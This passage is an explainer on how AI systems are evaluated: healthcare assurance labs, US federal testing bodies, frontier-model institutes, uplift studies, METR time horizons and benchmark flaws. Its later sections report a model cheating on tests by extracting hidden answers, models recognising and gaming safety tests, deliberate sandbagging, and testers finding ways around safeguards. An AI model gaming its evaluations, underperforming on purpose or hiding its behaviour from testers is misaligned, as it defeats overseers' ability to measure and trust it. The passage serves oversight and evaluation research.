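CHAI certified its first testing provider, the software company BeeKeeperAI, in May 2025. BeeKeeperAI would test heart failure models on patient data from Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. Its platform runs a developer's model on patient data in a secure environment, so neither the model nor the data has to be handed to the other side. The two schools had also prepared a master dataset that many developers could use. A simple test might take a week or two.

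This arrangement solved some problems, but it could not check how a model would perform at a particular hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* also reported that the developer could choose whether to publish the results, which weakened the promise of public report cards.

The provider also had no models to test when it opened. Michael Blum, who ran BeeKeeperAI, said many startups weren't as ready as they claimed, and that another test "could create waves" for those already selling a product. A developer has little reason to pay for a test that might hurt sales unless customers demand it.

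By then CHAI had moved away from the original plan. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea of a lab network collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term, although CHAI didn't announce a change until June 2025. He had thought hospitals would mainly want help before they bought AI, but they cared more about monitoring it afterwards. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

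CHAI began recommending companies that sell tools for managing AI in hospitals. In February 2026 it told them to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified, and later explained that it had moved to a broader partner program.

In October 2025, the deputy head of HHS and the head of the FDA accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and wrote that the department would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI soon afterwards. The government's opposition probably made the labs harder to revive, but it can't explain why the plan failed, because by Anderson's account CHAI had dropped it months earlier. Weak demand and the cost of local work seem to be better explanations.

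HHS agencies still support work on evaluation. In March 2026, NIH recommended a shared assurance lab for medical researchers. In September, the FDA awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a method in which a "jury" of language models evaluates AI-written radiology reports, using a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Both efforts could give hospitals better evaluation methods without deciding which products they may buy.

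Several states are setting up sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Anderson now considers the lack of proof that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. One reason to want that proof comes from a study of about 1,000 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* reports that most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies in the study had not gone through clinical testing.

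A narrower lab may have a better chance. The American Heart Association is working with Dandelion Health, a data company, on a lab that will test predictive AI only for heart and related conditions. The lab can reuse much of its data and expertise from one product to the next.

### Can federal agencies share their tests?

Federal agencies have an easier starting point than hospitals because they share a buyer, the General Services Administration (GSA). In 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models from different companies. In March 2026 GSA agreed with NIST's model-testing center, then called CAISI, to evaluate AI tools before agencies use them.

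The center supplies methods and tools and helps GSA choose benchmarks and test models in real federal work. GSA says the two plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Their agreement also covers tools for measuring performance after deployment, according to ExecutiveGov.

This could save the benefits office a lot of work. If GSA has already tested how well a language model resists prompt injection, the office can concentrate on its own scanners, search tool and clerks. But it can rely on GSA's test only if it knows what the testers did. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA did not answer questions about its current evaluation practices, its scoring or whether it would publish the assessments.

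USAi was free at first. On 1 September 2026, GSA announced on its website a platform fee on top of the cost of using the models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi*. GSA says it will handle buying and testing for agencies, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Steady income from the fee could pay for better testing, but a small agency might save the money and use a model that GSA hasn't tested.

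#### NIST's hidden tests

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program, which began in July 2026, lets organisations share test data without making it public. It has two kinds of participant:

- A data provider gives NIST a private dataset and a task to perform on it. It learns how well leading models do that task.
- A model provider submits a model. It learns how the model compares with others on the same data.

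Developers never see the data, so they can't train their models on it. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with the name of each model and a measure of uncertainty.

The benefits office could in principle offer 500 closed claims and find out which model reads them best without running the tests itself, but it would probably have to wait. According to NIST (2026), the program started with three tests and results from one model, and will at first accept only a very limited number of additions. The tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests and enough security to handle sensitive government data.

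NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting scores on the current tasks to carry over to new data. They also state that a result is not an endorsement.

#### MITRE's two NIST centers

In December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two centers, one for AI in manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) said it would operate both. Their main job is to get new AI built and adopted, though they might look like the sector labs that MITRE had hoped for.

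The manufacturing center has started a project that aims to use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The other center is meant to speed up the development of AI agents that detect and fix cyberthreats, according to NIST. The centers' work includes evaluation, and NIST also wants them to reduce the risks of insecure AI. But a factory or power company that wanted an outside opinion on one of these products would need another assessor.

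### What have the EU and Singapore built?

The European Union has spent far more on shared facilities. Since 2023, it has supported Testing and Experimentation Facilities for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and smart cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. The European Commission and the member states each pay about half. Each facility is a network of hospitals, farms or other sites in several countries, where companies can test products that are nearly ready for sale.

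This gives a company access to more than one setting, which is useful when performance varies between sites. The facilities sell many services, including advice on regulation, so counting their customers would not show how many systems they have tested. The customer is usually the company that makes the product, and a hospital that might buy the product can't assume it will see the results.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot did not need a new facility. In early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a body set up by the country's digital regulator, paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. Each pair tested an application in real use, and the foundation published the main lessons within a few months:

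- The risks worth testing depend on the application and its setting.
- Organisations rarely have suitable test data, so they should expect to create some.
- Testers often need to look at the steps inside an application as well as its final answer.
- A language model can help to score the results, but people need to check its judgement.

The first lesson is consistent with MITRE's case for testing systems where they are used. The pilot covered only seventeen applications, and the organisations volunteered, so it can't show how often AI systems fail. But it seems a better model for a country with little money, because the testers already had staff and tools, and everyone else could read what they learned.

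### What can a network share?

The table divides the work of a lab between a central body and the office or hospital that uses the AI.

| Part of the work | What the network can share | What each site must do |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Interview questions, lists of risks and plan templates | Apply them to its own use of the AI |
| Tools | Test software and simulated attacks | Run them on its own version and settings |
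| Test data | Hidden cases that many developers' models can face | Check whether the cases resemble its own |
| Model results | Scores and known weaknesses | Test the complete system |
| Incident data | Reports of failures elsewhere | Find out whether the same failure could happen there |
| Experiments with users | The design and the measurements | Use its own staff and workload |
| Monitoring | Software, and advice on when to investigate | Watch real cases and act on problems |
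| The decision to deploy | Examples of how others decided | Decide which risks to accept |

Methods are the easiest thing for labs to share, and they are most of what remains of the healthcare network. CHAI now produces guides, and a work group of nearly 100 people is writing some on cyberattacks that use frontier models, according to CHAI (2026). But sharing methods depends on publishing them. NIST's consortium of about 280 organisations could spread good test methods across sectors, but it has not shared records of its meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

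The local work is harder to fund, and a network could help more with it. A central lab could write the heart failure test once and send it to ten rural hospitals. Each hospital would run the test on its own patient records and return only the totals, so the records would never leave the hospital.

If each of the ten hospitals found 100 cases and the tool caught 80% of the combined 1,000, the plausible range for its overall catch rate would shrink from 71–87% to about 77–82%. The lab should still compare the hospitals' results before relying on the average. If the catch rate was 85% at most hospitals but only 50% at one, that hospital should stop using the tool until someone finds out why.

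## How do government institutes test frontier models?

An assurance lab tests whether the benefits office's claims software suits the office's work. A government testing institute might instead examine the language model inside that software to find out whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, or cause harm by itself.

| | Assurance lab | Government testing institute |
|---|---|---|
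| What do staff test? | The claims software, with its scanners and clerks | The language model, often before anyone can buy it |
| Who is the user? | A trained clerk acting in good faith | Someone who wants to misuse the model, or nobody, if it works alone as an agent |
| What does a high score suggest? | The software may be good enough to use | The model may need stronger safeguards |
| Who acts on the result? | The agency | The developer and the government |

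A model can have a dangerous capability without making the world more dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking what risk a model adds to the tools a person already has. A model adds little risk by reciting a chemistry textbook that anyone can borrow, but it could add much more by spotting the mistake that keeps ruining a beginner's experiments.

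Evaluators have to specify the harm they are worried about, who might cause it, and what that person can already do. They then look for the obstacle the model removes and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required.

Misuse tests measure what a model can do on request, so staff need a different kind of test for harm that a model causes without being asked. They can give an agent a task in a closed computer network, tell it what is off limits, and record whether it stays within those limits.

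The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during an evaluation, so testers also have to contain the agents they study. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to write voluntary principles for incidents in which agents go beyond their task during training or evaluation. It also plans to bring developers and evaluators together to discuss how to monitor and contain agents.

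### How CAISSI got its name

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, under President Biden. The institute was supposed to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and bring together a consortium of interested organisations.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The center's new tasks were to:

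- help companies develop voluntary security standards
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators
- lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, particularly in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry
- assess American and foreign AI systems, and look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones.

The center kept testing models, but its mandate now emphasised security and American competitiveness.

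The third name came from a presidential order in September 2026 directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that this is confusing because researchers use "super intelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking. In recent NIST documents, "SI" just means AI.

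The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is still the industry's main government contact for testing and still works through voluntary agreements.

Britain's institute also began as an AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

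### What did the developers agree to?

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. They did not require anyone to publish the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

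In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit its new mandate. This brought the number of developers with agreements to five, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes. Meta was not among them.

Participation is voluntary, so a developer can decide not to submit a model. The agreements also don't give the center power to stop a release.

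Developers frequently give the center versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose the normal version of a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous questions. The testers can't tell from the refusals whether the model could have answered correctly. If a version without safeguards answers 70 of the questions correctly, they know that the model can provide dangerous information and that the public's protection depends on the safeguards. Someone might find a way around those safeguards, or steal a copy of the model and remove them.

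Testers should also examine the version the developer intends to release. Testing the model without safeguards would overstate the help an ordinary user could get, and can't show how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

The agreements allow the center to test models in classified settings. This is useful when the test itself is sensitive, since correct answers to questions about weapons could help someone build one. But outside researchers can't check whether the questions were good or the scoring was fair.

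The center convenes the **TRAINS Taskforce**, a group of national security specialists from across the government. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the group. A standards agency is unlikely to employ all the weapons specialists it needs, so this seems a sensible way to find them.

By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The number of models it tested before release may be lower, because the agreements also cover models already on the market and the center might evaluate one model several times. The count also doesn't measure how thorough the tests were or how often they found a serious problem.

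### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a separate route for models with advanced cyber abilities when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified benchmarks of cyber ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
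2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, before more people can use the model.

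The 30 days come before a model's release to early users, which may be well before its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and doesn't set a minimum. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

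The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission. The Congressional Research Service sees three possible gaps in a voluntary scheme: major developers might not take part, the threshold might cover too few models, and the time allowed might be too short to find the risks.

The threshold also concerns only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that gave excellent advice on chemical weapons but was poor at hacking. The government would have to find that danger in another way, for example through CAISSI's agreements. NIST, CAISSI's parent, has only a consulting role in the new process.

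The government has also used stronger measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. This could make developers more willing to use the voluntary scheme and show their models to the government early, to avoid a later suspension, or less willing, for fear that a bad result would lead to one.

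In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The director doesn't set the standard alone, since the order involves the Treasury and CISA in developing the benchmarks. But all of them are government bodies and the benchmarks are secret, so the objection still has force.

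Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors, and names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center as one candidate. These centers already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision. Liu admits that adding an assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable. It would be easier if the assessor checked the benchmarks in advance, because checking each model would use up some of the 30 days.

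### DualChem: 600 questions about chemistry

Some of the government's tests come from private companies. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, announced DualChem on 28 October 2026. It is the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI that began in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

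"Dual-use" knowledge can serve good or bad purposes. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem contains realistic questions whose purpose is unclear. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, because the same process could produce something useful or harmful.

The 600 questions cover areas such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale withholds them from developers.

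Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models:

- The models typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%.
- Their judgements of how serious the dual-use risk was varied considerably from those of the experts.
- When a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it still answered in most cases.
- The models were not more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit was low.

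The last result seems the most worrying, because a good safeguard should at least weigh the possible harm of answering against the benefit, and Scale found no sign that the models were doing this. Answering a flagged question isn't always a mistake, since most people who ask about chemistry are probably students or chemists, and refusing would make the model less useful to them.

The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, if the questions are a fair sample of the field. A policymaker would also need to know how chemists and beginners do on the same questions. A model that beats most chemists would be more concerning than one that does no better than a student with a search engine.

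A NIST publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions outside the benchmark. The two can differ and need separate calculations, according to ExecutiveGov. The publication recommends a statistical model that can account for each question's difficulty. This would help if a benchmark contained many easy questions about one topic and only a few hard ones about another.

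NIST has also drafted advice on running automated benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

Even a perfect score on DualChem would not show how much a model helps a person. Someone may misunderstand a correct answer, lack the equipment to use it, or have been able to find it elsewhere. Sehwag's team wanted to know how much help a novice could get, but no novices took part in scoring the models.

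### UK AISI's simulated network

UK AISI tests whether models can carry out long cyberattacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks cut off from real ones. One of these ranges takes 32 steps to complete. A range can reveal problems that separate questions miss, because the model has to remember what it has learned, recover from mistakes and keep working towards a goal.

UK AISI reported results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic:

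| Version | Reported | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | About 7% to 65% |
| Later | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | About 26% to 88% |

The later version finished twice as many attempts, but ten attempts with each version are too few to establish that it was better. If nine successes fell at random among twenty attempts, two groups of ten would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, the testers would need about 42 attempts with each version.

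Both versions also need the same tools, time and computing budget, because a higher score might otherwise come from more generous test conditions.

The results do show that both versions could finish the range, because a single success is enough to prove that. They also give a rough idea of how reliable each version was. Even the bottom of the earlier version's interval could be serious in practice. Someone with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. (In a real network, the defenders might notice the failures and respond.)

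The number of steps also makes the final score sensitive to small improvements in reliability. Suppose, for simplicity, that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attack. A model that gets each step right 96.3% of the time will finish all 32 about 30% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time.

For the same reason, testers should record how far each attempt gets. An attempt that stops at step 5 and one that stops at step 31 both count as failures, but they suggest very different levels of ability.

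It's also unclear how well success on a range predicts success against real networks. A simulated network with no one defending it is easier to attack than a real one, and it may also be simpler than a large company's network. The result is good evidence that a model can carry out a long sequence of cyber tasks, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it attacked a particular bank.

### How does an uplift study work?

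"Uplift" is how much AI adds to what people could do without it. An uplift study measures this directly by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't.

A typical study might work like this:

1. The researchers choose a harmless task that requires many of the same skills as the dangerous one.
2. They recruit people who resemble the potential wrongdoer, such as biology students if they are worried about someone with basic training.
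3. They assign the participants at random to two groups. One can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and the AI.
4. Both groups get the same time, materials and instructions.
5. Judges who don't know which group each person was in assess the results.

The comparison group should have internet access because a real wrongdoer would too. Comparing the AI with no help at all would credit the model for information that anyone could look up. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined.

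Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed without the AI and 30 out of 100 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 22. The researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Needing so many people makes a good uplift study much slower and more expensive than a benchmark.

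CAISSI is writing guidance on these studies. It released a first draft on 24 November 2026 and is accepting public comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Shared methods would be particularly useful here because two studies of the same model could reach different conclusions if one recruited beginners and the other graduate students.

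#### A trial in a real laboratory

In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that represented steps in recovering a virus from genetic material. The trial did not find that AI helped them complete the main sequence of tasks. About 5% of those with AI completed it, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet.

However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people in either group succeeded. If nearly everyone fails for other reasons, such as poor laboratory technique, better advice may not change the final result. Researchers can reduce this problem by also measuring progress on each task, as they can with a cyber range.

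The models may not have helped novices in the lab because laboratory work depends on practical skills that a text-based model can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found another reason: the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It also found that newer models gave more accurate advice.

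This weakens the trial as evidence about current models. Bad advice was part of what held the novices back, and newer models give it less often. If practical skill had been the only obstacle, better advice would have made little difference, and the result might have remained valid for years. Researchers would need to run another trial to find out how much more successful the novices would be with a 2026 model, because they could still misunderstand good advice or carry it out badly.

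### What have developers changed after government tests?

When CAISI announced the agreements in May 2026, it said they supported "voluntary product improvements" but didn't name any. Two of the developers have given the clearest examples.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to technical fixes or changes in how it enforced its policies.

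Anthropic published a similar account the same month. The American and British institutes had tested the safeguards on its models and found several ways around them. Anthropic said it fixed some of the weaknesses and, in response to one discovery, restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

These results are useful, and they came from testers with unusually good access. But a developer has reason to publicise the problems it fixed and say less about those it did not fix. Neither company gave a full list of the institutes' findings, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them led to changes. They would also need to see repeat tests to judge the fixes, because a fix that stops one attack may leave a similar one working.

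## Can the tests keep up with frontier capability?

After a developer fixes a weakness that a government institute found, the institute can repeat its test to check the fix. But tests of frontier models lose their value quickly. A test may be too easy for the next model, or contain mistakes that matter more as scores rise. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and an agent may damage someone's real systems during a test.

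### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the staff work it out:

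1. They pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and average the times of the successful attempts. For the rest, they mostly rely on experts' estimates.
2. They have the agent attempt each task six times.
3. They check the attempts for cheating, with software and then by hand.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs.
5. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

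The curve can take this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, close to the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Then k is 1, and the same curve gives a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more short tasks.

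A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon is weak evidence of how agents perform on other work. Even within those fields, success is uneven. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

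### Running out of hard tasks

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person that long. Even a model that completed all five could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 55% on tasks of that length, by the same formula that bounds the failure rate after a run with no failures.

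Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours.

Because there are so few failures, the estimate also depends more on how the analysts fit the curve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

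METR (2026) had moved to this larger suite only in January, so it reached the limit in little more than three months.

#### Three answers for one model

In June 2026, METR ran into a different difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden checks.

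METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

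How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do a week's programming should count cheating as failure, because the work isn't done. But for someone worried about hacking, the cheating is evidence of a relevant skill, because the model found a hole in a computer system that the system's builders had missed.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. When an outside test stops working, the tester may have to rely more on the developer it is supposed to check.

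#### Would a stricter standard help?

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's suite looks exhausted only because a 50% success rate is such a low bar. He points out that plenty of room remains if METR requires 80% or 95%.

This is a good argument for anyone buying AI to do a job, since the benefits office would not want claims software that is right only half the time, however long the claims. It is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can often try again after a failure. A model that succeeds half the time may therefore already be dangerous, as with UK AISI's simulated networks.

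#### FrontierMath

Mathematics has had the same problem. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark with 50 extremely hard problems, and the best model solved about 5%. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model later solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

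The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model at launch would still have solved fewer than 9% of the rest.

### Mistakes in the tests

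SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was long a standard test of coding ability. A model tries to fix a fault in real software, and a program runs checks on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

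The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Bad checks lower a model's score and familiar problems raise it, so nobody can correct for both without knowing how much each contributed. OpenAI chose to audit problems that models had failed, so it was more likely to find checks that were too strict than checks that let bad solutions through.

Mistakes like these do more damage as models improve. Suppose a benchmark marks every answer to 5% of its questions as wrong. Those faults cause about 5% of the recorded failures for a model that can answer half of all questions correctly, but about 71% for a model that can answer 98%, so most of the failures seen when comparing two excellent models come from the benchmark's errors.

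#### Tidy tasks and real work

A test without errors can still give the wrong impression of what a model can do at work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and argues that METR measured how long humans take on them using a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR acknowledges the first point, and its original paper lists several ways the tasks differ from real ones. For example, there are no other agents to work with, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

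Companies have begun to publish figures from real use, and these are much lower than those projected from tests. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds at 80% of research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for unclear requests and faulty tools. A projection from METR's results gives horizons 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

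Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might finish up to ten times faster. Employees also choose which tasks to give the AI, and they may hand over harder ones as it improves. But these factors probably don't explain the whole gap, and an agency that buys an agent for office work should expect it to do worse than METR's chart suggests. An attacker can pick the tidy tasks that agents do well.

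### What if the model knows it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The model may mention this in its answer or written reasoning, or the only signs may be in its internal activity.

In an experimental OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. More recent models show it too:

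- Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reached 43% in its automated behaviour audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the passage.
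- Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. The finding comes from Neo Research and covers models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports. DeepSeek's model remarked in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

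These percentages don't form a single trend, because the companies measure different things. Anthropic's figure comes from an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice.

#### What happens to a clean result

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 scenarios without doing anything harmful. If the scenarios are a fair sample of real use, the upper bound on its rate of harmful behaviour is about 0.3%. Now suppose the model behaved well in 430 of them because it had recognised a test. Only the other 570 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the bound rises to about 0.5%.

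That is a small loss, but the calculation assumes that the testers can identify the 430. If the model recognised all 1,000 as tests and the tools missed this, the clean result is no direct evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

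A model's awareness that it is being tested does not prove that it would misbehave in real use. Anthropic allows its models to point out that they may be in a test, as long as they behave the same way regardless. Cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and criticizes Anthropic's system card for hardly estimating it. Anthropic reports that awareness influenced 43% of the transcripts, but not whether it made the model behave better, worse or just differently.

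A lab could measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model shares private records in 1% of the obvious tests and 8% of the realistic ones, the lab should worry. If the rates are about equal, awareness matters less, though the model may still have recognised the realistic version as a test.

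A related weakness of tests for dangerous abilities is that a model can "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it could. The Risk Report says a person might instruct a model to do this, or the model might choose to, for example to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A low score on a weapons test therefore might not be evidence that the model lacks the ability, although a high score is still good evidence that it has it.

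For a similar reason, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because it might have learned to hide it. Good results may therefore be alarming, as bad results are, so testers need some other way to check a model's behaviour.

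### When the test itself does harm

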